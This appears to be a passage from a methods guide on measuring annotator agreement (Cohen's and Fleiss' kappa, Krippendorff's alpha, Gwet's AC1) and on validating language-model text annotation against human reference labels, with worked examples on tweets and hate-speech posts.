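| Fleiss' kappa | three or more, equally many per text | no | no |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | yes | yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | two or more | yes | through AC2 |

With complete data and unordered categories, alpha and the kappas are usually close. In *PerSo* (2026), three annotators labelled the emotion in persuasive conversations with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.622 and an alpha of 0.625. For two annotators, alpha and Cohen's kappa differ slightly, though rarely enough to matter in practice. James calls them mathematically equivalent in this case, but Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that Cohen's kappa keeps each annotator's rate of saying yes separate, whereas alpha pools the rates and adds a small correction for sample size.

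### The same 85% with a rare category

AC1 behaves differently. Suppose A and B label a second set of 100 tweets, in which hostility is rare. Both say yes to 3 and no to 82, so they again agree on 85. A alone says yes to 8, and B alone to 7.

| | Balanced set | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 40 | 3 |
| Both no | 45 | 82 |
| Only A says yes | 10 | 8 |
| Only B says yes | 5 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
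| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Annotator A now labels 11 of the 100 tweets "yes", and annotator B labels 10 "yes". Random labels at those rates would match on 0.11 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.90 = 81.2% of the tweets, and in almost all of those matches both labels would be "no". The observed agreement of 85% is barely higher, so kappa is only (0.85 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.20.

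Alpha is based on disagreement and has nearly the same value. The pool has 200 labels, 21 yes and 179 no, and two labels drawn from it at random differ 18.9% of the time. A and B differ on 15% of the tweets, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.189 = 0.21.

For AC1, $p$ is 21/200, or 0.105, which puts chance agreement at only 18.8%. The same 85% is now far above chance:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.85 - 0.188}{1 - 0.188} = 0.82$$

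With two categories, AC1's chance term is exactly 1 minus the pooled chance term in Fleiss' kappa. Both equal 0.5 when the categories are balanced. As one category becomes rare, AC1's term falls toward 0 and the kappa term rises toward 1.

### Is the low kappa a defect?

When most items fall into one category, kappa can be low even if annotators agree on nearly all of them. Many researchers call this the kappa paradox, or prevalence paradox, and recommend AC1 for such data. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from October 2026. Two researchers independently judged whether a Gemini model had correctly labeled Reddit posts about harm from AI. For the label identifying who suffered the harm, they agreed on 12 of 14 posts (85.7%), but kappa was 0.000, while AC1 was 0.835.

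Kappa was zero here because one researcher approved all 14 labels. Rowe and colleagues explain that this happens when one annotator gives the same answer every time. The other researcher approved 12, so chance agreement is 1 × 12/14, the same as the observed agreement. Kappa would still have been zero if they had approved only four. It was also zero for two other questions, with 8 and 12 posts. In a check of 100 posts that the team had balanced between predicted harm and no harm, kappa was 0.783 and AC1 was 0.815.

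Rowe and colleagues describe kappa as "heavily deflated" and take the other two measures as evidence of strong reliability. That seems too generous for the 14 posts, because a person who approves everything may be judging a good model carefully or may not be reading, and we can't tell which from these data. A kappa of zero poorly describes two people who agreed 12 times, but nobody has collected the evidence needed to treat 0.835 as a sign of strong reliability.

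Some low kappas, however, clearly reflect poor agreement. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), three reviewers marked which elements were present in 232 safety narratives. They were unanimous on contributing factors 94.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.059. All of that unanimity came from 220 narratives in which no reviewer marked a contributing factor. In the other 12, at least one reviewer marked one, but all three never did. The reviewers were unanimous on human factors less often, 83.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.772. Someone who relied on the percentages would therefore put more trust in the labels for contributing factors, which are the less reliable of the two.

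AC1 can also be high when annotators ignore the texts. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who marked each item at random with a probability of 20%. Fleiss' kappa was near 0, as it should be for random labels, but AC1 averaged 0.53. The effect is stronger in the rare-category example, where two people who marked 10.5% of the tweets at random would be expected to score about 0.77 on AC1. Much of A and B's AC1 of 0.82 therefore comes from the rarity of the category.

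Other work that Menzner and Leidner review shows the same disagreement. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao found in simulations that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than kappa does, and recommended it for small, lopsided samples. Vach and Gerke replied, in effect, that this stability is no help because AC1 uses a different model of chance agreement and so measures something different from kappa.

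The word "paradox" reflects a fair complaint that kappa is a poor measure of annotators' skill, because it also depends on how common each category is. Suppose two annotators each mislabel one tweet in ten at random, whatever its category. Their expected kappa is 0.64 if half of the tweets are hostile but 0.12 if 2% are, even though they are just as careful in both collections.

Kappa is a much better guide to the annotators' labels. In a sample of 1,000 tweets from the second collection, each annotator on average finds 18 of the 20 hostile tweets but also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so about 84% of the tweets labelled hostile are false alarms. These labels should not be used to study hostile tweets, as the kappa of 0.12 correctly suggests.

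Shared "no" answers should count for more when the annotators' main task is to confirm that something is absent. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers with a checklist of possible aircraft defects, where almost every box should stay empty. But the empty boxes should count only if someone considered each one. In a small illustration by Menzner and Leidner, three annotators looked for 31 kinds of bias in four news sentences and never used 20 of the kinds. AC1 was 0.90 over the full list and 0.65 over the 11 kinds in use, while the Fleiss-type coefficient was 0.23 both times. A researcher could therefore raise AC1 just by adding irrelevant categories.

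They advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting raw agreement and prevalence next to it. They also recommend showing agreement separately for yes and no, which settles most arguments about a particular data set. In the rare-category example, A and B gave 21 yes labels between them, and 6 of those (29%) were on tweets where they agreed. For no, the figure is 164 of 179 (92%). In the balanced set, the two figures are 84% and 86%.

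### Where the thresholds come from

To judge whether a coefficient is high enough, many researchers use a scale that the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch were discussing an example in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and they said that the divisions were arbitrary.

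Under Krippendorff's stricter customary rule, researchers accept variables with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.800, and reject the rest. The rule began as a working policy in a 1969 study of violence on television. Krippendorff bases the required alpha on the consequences of being wrong, so a study on which lives depend needs a higher alpha than an exploratory one.

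Fleiss proposed another scale, with "excellent" starting at about 0.75. A and B's score of 0.70 on the balanced set is substantial by Landis and Koch's scale, fair to good by Fleiss's, and good enough only for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule. The data provide no basis for choosing among the three.

A sample of 100 tweets gives only a rough estimate of kappa. For the kappa of 0.70, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.84, which ranges from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement. For the rare-category set, the interval is −0.07 to 0.47. James recommends always reporting these intervals, because a coefficient alone looks more precise than it is.

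Agreement also varies widely between tasks, and a fixed cut-off makes no allowance for this. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures from earlier research. Two raters who looked for wrongly used prepositions reached a kappa of 0.63. Five raters who judged the clickbait strength of 38,517 tweets reached 0.21, and 56 raters who judged hate speech in only 20 tweets had an alpha of 0.18. For the quality of summaries, experts had an alpha of 0.41 and crowd workers 0.49, so expertise doesn't always raise agreement. A cut-off of 0.800 would exclude all of these data sets, even though raters may not be able to agree much more on some of the questions.

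Even the lowest possible percent agreement depends on the number of annotators and categories. When three people choose between two categories, at least two must agree, so percent agreement averaged over pairs can't fall below a third. Menzner and Leidner consider universal labels such as "good" and "poor" particularly inappropriate for this reason. James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace cut-offs with replication, which means repeating the labelling and measuring how well the new labels agree with the old. This is more informative but requires paying for the labels twice.

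### Six people and 100 tweets

Sentiment is a good test of these measures because it looks easy to classify. In *Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment*, Weigle (2026) compared six people, three sentiment tools and three large language models on 100 tweets. The tools were TextBlob and VADER, which score texts without a large language model, and a Twitter-adapted version of RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model. The large models were Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4-Maverick, all open models from 2025 that are well behind the best models of late 2026.

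The six annotators showed only "fair" agreement when they chose among positive, negative and neutral labels. *A Battle of Opinions* (2025), an earlier post on the blog of the research group WS-DL, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same project before it used large language models. The tweets mentioned Site C in Khayelitsha, a South African township, and the project studied how safe residents felt.

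| | Three classes | Negative or not | Positive or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Three tools (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa and the human majority (Cohen's kappa) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Agreement between the human annotators is higher with two classes than with three, because disagreements over "neutral" or "positive" no longer count when the only question is whether a tweet is negative. WS-DL concludes that negative sentiment was easier to identify, but Fleiss' kappa among the six people was slightly higher for positive sentiment (0.48) than for negative (0.45). With 100 tweets, that difference is too small to support either view. The RoBERTa row is not comparable with the first row, because a majority vote removes much of what is peculiar to each annotator.

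The pairwise kappas show disagreements that the overall kappa of 0.45 obscures. Raters 1 and 6 had a kappa of 0.80 on whether a tweet was negative but only 0.34 on whether it was positive, so they differed mainly over where "neutral" ends and "positive" begins. On negative tweets, Rater 2 had an average kappa of 0.24 with the other five raters, who averaged 0.52 among themselves. Rater 2's agreement with the others on positive tweets was unremarkable. Rater 2 seems to have had a different idea of what counts as negative, which a conversation during the pilot might have revealed.

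Weigle also found that the large language models agreed "substantially" with one another and moderately to substantially with the human raters. The RoBERTa model matched the human ratings best.

Language models also agreed with each other more than people did in *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of political pressure on the Federal Reserve. Three people labelled news articles with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.50, while three models reached 0.74. But the models had identical prompts and overlapping training data, so their higher agreement may partly reflect shared errors.

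### Perfect agreement on the wrong thing

Human annotators can also agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose 20 tweets out of 100 are hostile under the codebook, and two annotators both mark as hostile exactly the tweets that contain the word "idiot". Ten tweets contain it, of which six are hostile and four are friends teasing each other. The annotators agree on all 100 tweets, so percent agreement is 100% and every coefficient in this section equals 1. But both have missed 14 of the 20 hostile tweets and wrongly flagged four harmless ones, so only 82 of each annotator's 100 labels are right.

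If two careful readers each label 95% of the same tweets correctly and make their mistakes independently, they should agree on about 90% of the tweets, with a kappa of about 0.73. Researchers applying Krippendorff's threshold would accept the word-spotters' labels without reservation but draw only tentative conclusions from the careful readers' labels.

Something like this seems to have happened with programmers' comments on GitHub. *On the Subjectivity of Emotions in Software Projects* (2022) compares the data set's original labels, which followed written guidelines, with the median judgement of new participants. One comment reads "oh nice find, that's been bugging the crap out of me". The original label was negative, although the programmer is praising a colleague. The study attributes this to the labellers reacting to "bugging" and "crap". That explanation is a guess, and the data set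 had only seven such severe conflicts, but in most of them the original label matched the tone of single words.

A researcher can also raise agreement openly by asking an easier question. In *Sentiment Analysis in the News* (2013), annotators of quotations from news stories at first agreed less than 50% of the time. Agreement rose to 60% after the researchers told them to label only the sentiment towards the person or thing under discussion and to ignore whether the news itself was good or bad. The new rule removed a real confusion, but it also excluded opinions that a writer conveys by omission or emphasis. The resulting labels are better for studying openly stated opinion, but they would miss much of what matters in a study of media bias, and researchers could not detect this from the higher agreement.

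Time pressure can unintentionally have a similar effect. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may inflate agreement. An agreement coefficient can't reveal such a shortcut, but researchers can test for it with texts where the shortcut and the codebook lead to different labels. A researcher who suspects that annotators are just looking for the word "idiot" could add some insulting tweets without it and some affectionate ones with it, and check how the annotators label them.

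## Scoring a model against the reference labels

Agreement coefficients treat two annotators alike, but when a researcher scores a model, one set of labels is the standard, so the direction of a mistake matters. A model can miss a hateful post or flag a harmless one, and these mistakes are rarely equally serious.

### One table, several scores

Suppose a reference set holds 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful. A model flags 70 of these and 90 of the others.

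| | Model: hateful | Model: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: hateful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Reference: not hateful | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of posts on which the two labels match, here 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. A rule that never flags anything would be more accurate, at 90%.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, 70 out of 160, or 0.44. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags, 70 out of 100, or 0.70. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean:

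$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.4375 \times 0.70}{0.4375 + 0.70} = 0.54$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A model that flagged every post would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, but an F1 of only 0.18.

F1 for the hateful category leaves out the 810 harmless posts that the model did not flag. The harmless category has its own F1, 0.93 in this example. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

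| Measure | The model | A rule that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 90% |
| Precision (hateful) | 0.44 | undefined |
| Recall (hateful) | 0.70 | 0 |
| F1 (hateful) | 0.54 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0 |

Which of these scores matters more depends on how the labels will be used. If a person rereads every flagged post, low precision only adds reading time, so recall matters more. If a researcher wants to study the language of hateful posts, low precision is a serious problem because more than half of the flagged posts are harmless.

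For a researcher who only wants to know how common hate is, the balance between false alarms and misses also matters. The model labels 16% of posts as hate when the true share is 10%, because its 90 false alarms outnumber its 30 misses. A model with 30 of each would get the share exactly right while still mislabelling 60 posts. Researchers can also use the reference labels to correct such an estimate.

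Precision also changes with prevalence, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model catches 70% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its precision is 0.88 when half the posts are hateful, 0.44 when 10% are, and 0.07 when 1% are. Precision on a sample enriched with hateful posts is therefore too high until the researcher weights the sample to match the true prevalence.

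*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examines signs of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, using an enriched sample because such signs are rare. The model matched a single human annotator on 92.4% of 2,959 labels. The paper presents this figure as agreement under targeted sampling, not as accuracy in the wider population.

### How many texts to label

A score on a sample is an estimate, and small samples give rough ones. If a model labels 45 texts out of 50 correctly, its observed accuracy $\hat{p}$ is 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples, is

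$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of texts and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from about 79% to 96%. The model may be getting one text in five wrong, or one in 25.

Recall is harder to estimate from a small sample when the category is rare. If 5% of texts belong to a category, a random sample of 50 contains 2.5 of them on average, and about one such sample in 13 contains none. With three cases, recall can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

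Even a set of 1,000 posts gives imprecise estimates of recall and precision. The interval for accuracy is narrow, from 86% to 90%, but recall is calculated from only the 100 hateful posts, so its interval is 0.60 to 0.78. The interval for precision is 0.36 to 0.51.

To plan a reference set, a researcher can turn the calculation round and ask how many texts would give a tolerable margin of error $m$. The usual approximation is

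$$n = \frac{z^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

with $p$ as the expected score. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) works through a linguistic example with an expected accuracy of 96% and a margin of one percentage point, which requires about 1,475 texts. A correction for the size of the collection lowers this slightly, to 1,433 for a collection of 50,000 and 1,461 for one of 150,000. The paper describes such samples as 1% to 3% of the data, but nobody should take that as a rule. A collection of ten million texts would still need only about 1,475.

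For a rare category, the researcher has to plan the number of cases. Estimating a recall of around 0.70 to within ten points takes about 81 hateful posts. If 5% of posts are hateful, finding that many means labelling about 1,600 random posts, and a margin of five points would mean labelling about 6,500. This amount of labelling is the main reason to enrich a sample, despite the complications of weighting.

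*Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) recommends labelling 250 to 1,250 random texts, and many more when a category makes up less than 1% of the collection. The lower end of that range suits only common categories, since 250 texts would contain about a dozen cases of a category that makes up 5% of the collection. For the test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), 100 to 150 texts are enough at the stricter of two settings, but the test only shows whether a model can replace an annotator.

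Comparing two models requires looking at the texts where only one is right, as well as at their overall scores. Suppose model A scores 90% and model B 86% on the same 200 texts, with only A right on 12 texts and only B right on 4. On the other 184, the models are both right or both wrong, so those texts don't show which is better. Sixteen coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time, so A's lead could well be luck.

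*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* uses a paired bootstrap for F1, which has no such simple test. A program draws a new sample from the test texts, with repeats allowed, scores both models on it and records the difference. After 10,000 rounds, the spread of the differences indicates how easily chance could have produced the gap between their scores.

### Separate texts for tuning and scoring

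Researchers rarely keep their first prompt. They look at the model's mistakes, reword the instructions and try again. This is sensible, but it means the texts they used are no longer a fair test.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 100 labelled texts and reports the best score, when every prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance will move the scores a few points up or down. If the prompts' mistakes were unrelated, the best score would average about 87%, seven points above the true accuracy. Real prompts for one model share most of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller, but reporting the best score still biases the estimate upward.

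Tuning and scoring should use separate parts of the reference set. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* used 70% of the human-labelled responses to set thresholds and kept the other 30% only for the final evaluation. It also kept all variants of the same test case in the same part, so that the final evaluation would not contain near copies of texts used for tuning.

Choosing the best of several models has the same effect as choosing the best of several prompts. The held-out texts work only once. If the researcher revises the prompt after a disappointing final score, those texts have become tuning texts, and a fair score requires new ones.

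### Fixing the version of the model

A score applies only to the model, prompt and settings that produced it. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that seemingly minor choices, such as the wording of a prompt or which model to use, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points, even on fairly simple tasks.

The model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) warn that OpenAI updates models with "latest" in their names without notice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that companies may also alter the software around a model and eventually withdraw old versions, which makes the check impossible to repeat. Researchers can avoid most of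 these problems by downloading an open-weight model and keeping it, though changes in hardware or software can still affect the output.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want researchers to report the exact model version, prompt, settings, software and date of access, and to run the labelling several times. They would accept a replication whose score falls within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations from the original average. In three runs on political advertising, the open model Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. These scores are very stable, but many researchers would find them too low for the model to be useful.

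Changes in a model over time may be harmless. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, ran 14 tasks on GPT-4 in April 2023 and again in November. Accuracy rose by 0.007 and F1 by 0.022. They could measure these changes only because they had human labels to score both runs against.

### Test sets that the model may have seen

Many well-known labelled datasets are on the public web, and developers train models on enormous amounts of web text. A model may therefore have been trained on a test text together with its label, which makes its score too high. This problem is called contamination. Outsiders can seldom check for it because the developers of closed models don't publish their training data. Li and Flanigan (2023, cited in Pangakis and Wolken) compared results on datasets from before and after the models' training period and concluded that contamination was widespread.

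One way around this problem is to use new texts. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had 59 models sort 1,000 freshly generated posts about academic research into categories such as praise, critique and sarcasm. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99% of the posts.

Haman took the reference labels from three other models, kept a post only if all three agreed on its label, and then checked the labels personally. The result therefore covers clear cases and mostly measures agreement between models. Even so, the small model Llama 3.2 3B got only 4% of the hard sarcastic posts right.

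### Twenty-seven tasks behind passwords

Pangakis and Wolken kept human labels as the reference and avoided public test sets. They collected 11 datasets used in recent articles in leading journals, which were either stored in password-protected archives or obtained directly from the researchers. From these datasets they made 27 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a Cold War document concerned military matters. Crowd workers had labelled about a fifth of the tasks, and experts or research assistants had labelled the rest.

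They used GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, and followed a workflow that they recommend to others:

1. Write a codebook for people and the model to share.
2. Have the model label 250 texts that people have already labelled, and compare.
3. Study the model's mistakes and revise the prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on 1,000 other labelled texts, and use only that score to decide whether the model is good enough.

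The earlier version of the study, by Pangakis and colleagues, gives the fullest picture of the results:

| | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

GPT-4's accuracy was at least 0.67 on all 27 tasks, but on nine of them its precision or recall was below 0.5. On those nine, it missed more than half of the texts it should have found, flagged more texts wrongly than correctly, or both. Its performance could also vary widely on the same texts, with an F1 of 0.81 on one task and 0.26 on another that used the same collection of political speeches.

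Some of the low precision is probably due more to rare categories than to the model misreading the text, for the arithmetic reason given above. The study also treats the original human labels as correct, so any errors in them count against the model. Checking is still necessary, because labels with an F1 of 0.26 are unusable whatever the cause.

Recall was higher than precision on 20 of the tasks, which suggests using such a model as a first filter. In the example of the 1,000 posts, a person would read the 160 posts the model flagged and find 70 of the 100 hateful ones.

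Revising the prompt helped only a little, mainly by raising precision. Pangakis and Wolken measured this gain on the same 250 texts they had used to revise the prompt, so their estimate is probably too high. Changing the randomness setting made no clear difference.

They also compared GPT-4 with BERT, a much smaller model trained on human labels for each task. With 250 labelled texts to learn from, BERT did worse than GPT-4 on 18 of the 27 tasks. With 1,000, it did better on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough data. A team that already has a large reference set may therefore get better results by training a small classifier on part of it.

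### Scores of newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* allows a direct comparison, because it puts 19 models available in 2026 through 18 tasks on which GPT-4 has published scores from 2023. The best newer model beat GPT-4 on all but two. Five of the tasks give an idea of the range, with macro-F1 out of 100:

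| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4 (2023) | Best of 19 models (2026) | RoBERTa trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 25.0 | 17.5 | 92.5 | 99.2 |
| Political slant of news articles | 33.3 | 51.5 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Emotion | 16.7 | 50.6 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| Stance | 33.3 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 36.1 |
| Empathy in peer support | 33.3 | 6.4 | 31.4 | 71.6 |

GPT-4's score on figurative language was worse than guessing, so part of the later gain may come from later models giving their answers in a usable form. On empathy, even the best model of 2026 did no better than chance. RoBERTa, which was trained on human labels for each task, still had the best score on 9 of the 17 tasks where its score is known. All the test sets are public and older than the models, so contamination could have raised any of the newer scores.

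The best evidence on labels that no model can have memorised comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who drew 100 random texts from each of 14 published political science studies and gave them new labels. Excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest of their 13 models, the models' average alpha with the human annotators ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 on the seven tasks where people agreed most, and from 0.29 to 0.44 on the other seven.

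These figures are not comparable with GPT-4's F1 scores, and the study did not rerun the 27 tasks. However, it suggests that results still differ greatly between tasks, at least partly because some tasks are harder for everyone. With only 100 texts per study, changing a single label can also shift alpha sharply when a category is rare.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that a model labeled evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and almost as accurately as a senior researcher. The study still found overall agreement too low for training a classifier, and it calls for a check on every new task.

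### Splitting the errors

Two models with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Suppose both label 80 out of 100 tweets correctly on a five-point sentiment scale. The first is off by one point on each of the other 20, and the second is off by three. Both have 80% accuracy, even though the first model's labels are closer to the reference labels.

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat an error of one step as a problem with the boundary between categories, and suggest adding examples that mark the boundary. They treat a larger error as a misunderstanding of the concept, and suggest rewriting the definitions.

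Near misses can distort an average more than larger errors do, though. If the first model's 20 errors are all one step too positive, they raise the average sentiment by 0.2 points. If half of the second model's errors are too high and half too low, the average doesn't change.

Xu and colleagues also try to separate errors that come from the task from errors that come from the model. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on four education tasks, including the grammar of learners' sentences and how far a teacher builds on a student's remark. Two graduate students labelled 40 of the texts for each task. If these annotators make near misses at a rate $h$ and the model at a rate $m$, the method attributes

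$$T = \frac{h}{h+m} \times m$$

to the task and the rest of $m$ to the model. It treats larger errors in the same way.

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the part attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point on every task, while the model's part shrank. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their method, but the formula produces much of that pattern. With $h$ at 10%, a fall in the model's near misses from 30% to 20% lowers the task's part only from 7.5% to 6.7%, whatever caused the errors. The formula also attributes half of a model's errors to the model even when it errs exactly as often as people do.

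The formula also doesn't account for whether people and the model make mistakes on the same texts. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera examine this more directly by comparing several models' errors text by text. Combining the models' labels can cancel some of the mistakes if the models miss different texts, but not if they all miss the same ones. In that case, someone has to reread those texts to find out why the models missed them.

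Repeated labeling can also help a researcher decide which labels to distrust in texts that nobody has checked. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text at least five times, with some randomness in its output. About 85% of the texts received the same label every time, and accuracy on these was about 19 points higher than on the rest.

Asking a model how confident it is costs less than checking it against human labels, but its stated confidence can differ widely from its accuracy. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* found that the typical gap between the two was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Jev, a model built to return a label with a confidence score, was at least 90% confident on 78% of the empathy texts, but it labelled only 38% of those correctly.

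## Mistakes in the human labels

Accuracy, precision and recall are calculated as if the reference labels were correct, but some labels are wrong. Others look wrong only because two people read the same text differently.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses two short texts to distinguish label variation from label error. Two annotators have to decide whether each text is offensive. They disagree about "You're being ridiculous" because they differ on how rude a remark must be to count as offensive, and each gives the same answer when asked again. If the codebook doesn't specify this threshold, both labels are defensible, and the disagreement is label variation. They also disagree about "Whatever you say, boss". Both believe that sarcasm is offensive, but one misses the sarcasm and answers "not offensive". That is a label error, because the annotator's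 reason for the label is false. Both disagreements appear in the data as one "offensive" label and one "not offensive" label.

### What errors do to a score

Take a task with two categories, a model that is right about 95% of the texts, and reference labels that are right about 90%. If the model and the annotators make their mistakes independently, their labels match when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer:

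$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

The model scores 86%, and about two thirds of its apparent mistakes are really the annotators'. A perfect model would score 90%.

The result is very different if the model and the annotators go wrong on the same texts. Let $e_m$ be the model's error rate, $e_h$ the error rate of the human labels, and $s$ the share of texts that both get wrong. With two categories,

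$$\text{score} = 1 - e_m - e_h + 2s$$

| Model | Actually right | Texts that both get wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Strong, with independent errors | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Strong, with only errors the annotators also made | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Weaker, with all the annotators' errors and others | 85% | 10% | 95% |

The measured score therefore understates a good model's accuracy when its errors are independent of the human labelers' errors, and overstates a weak model's accuracy when it shares their errors. The weaker model in the table is wrong three times as often as the strong model with independent errors, yet it scores nine points higher.

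Independent errors distort comparisons between models less than shared errors do. In this example, they shrink the gap between two models by a fifth but don't change which one scores higher. A researcher who knows that the labels are 90% accurate can also calculate the model's true accuracy, (0.86 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.95. The same correction gives the wrong answer when errors are shared, and a researcher can't tell from the score whether they are.

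Labelling mistakes distort scores more when a category is rare. In the earlier sample of 1,000 tweets with 20 hostile ones, an annotator who mislabelled one tweet in ten marked 18 hostile tweets and 98 harmless ones as hostile. Scored against those labels, a perfect model has a precision of 0.90 but a recall of only 0.16, because the 98 harmless tweets are counted as hostile ones it missed.

### Asking annotators to stand by their labels

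To tell an error from a defensible reading, a researcher needs to know why the annotator chose the label. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected these reasons for 500 pairs of sentences. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Four annotators each gave every pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who wrote them, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who chose it still accepted their own explanation.

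In one item, the premise is that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the hypothesis is that their presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One also chose entailment, with an explanation about a speaker who does not understand something, although neither sentence has a speaker. In the second round, everyone rejected that explanation, including the annotator who wrote it.

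Another pair is harder to classify. The premise is that the price of a newspaper preprint "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction and later withdrew it, presumably because a lowest price doesn't limit the highest. Two of the other three judges thought the annotator's explanation for the label made sense. The label is an error under the study's rule, but it would be valid under a rule based on what the other judges accept.

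The annotators did not stand by 221 of their explanations, or 11%. The 500 pairs had received 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and 129 of these (15%) were errors. Without these errors, the pairs still had 1.5 labels each on average, so much of the disagreement remained. This error rate is probably higher than in ordinary data, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues took their sentences from a collection in which earlier annotators had disagreed.

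Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the labels that annotators had withdrawn were removed, and to 0.69 when only labels accepted by most of the other annotators were kept. The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, since removing labels that others reject tends to increase agreement. The method also misses wrong labels that the annotator still believes are right. And because annotators saw everyone's explanations, some may have given up a defensible reading after seeing a more persuasive one.

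The study also tested cheaper ways of finding errors, each of which ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. GPT-4's top 100 contained 46 real errors, about as many as a ranking based on the other annotators' judgements (47). Ranking labels by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen them found 35, and older programs that track how a classifier learns each label found 18 to 24. A random ranking would find about 15. Most of GPT-4's false alarms were valid labels on pairs with more than one valid label, so deleting everything it flagged would also remove a good deal of valid variation.

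### Where the errors come from

Chew and colleagues used the same data to study the sources of error. Their model comes from survey research and psychological testing, which treat an answer as a true value plus several kinds of error. For annotator $i$, text $j$ and occasion $t$,

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

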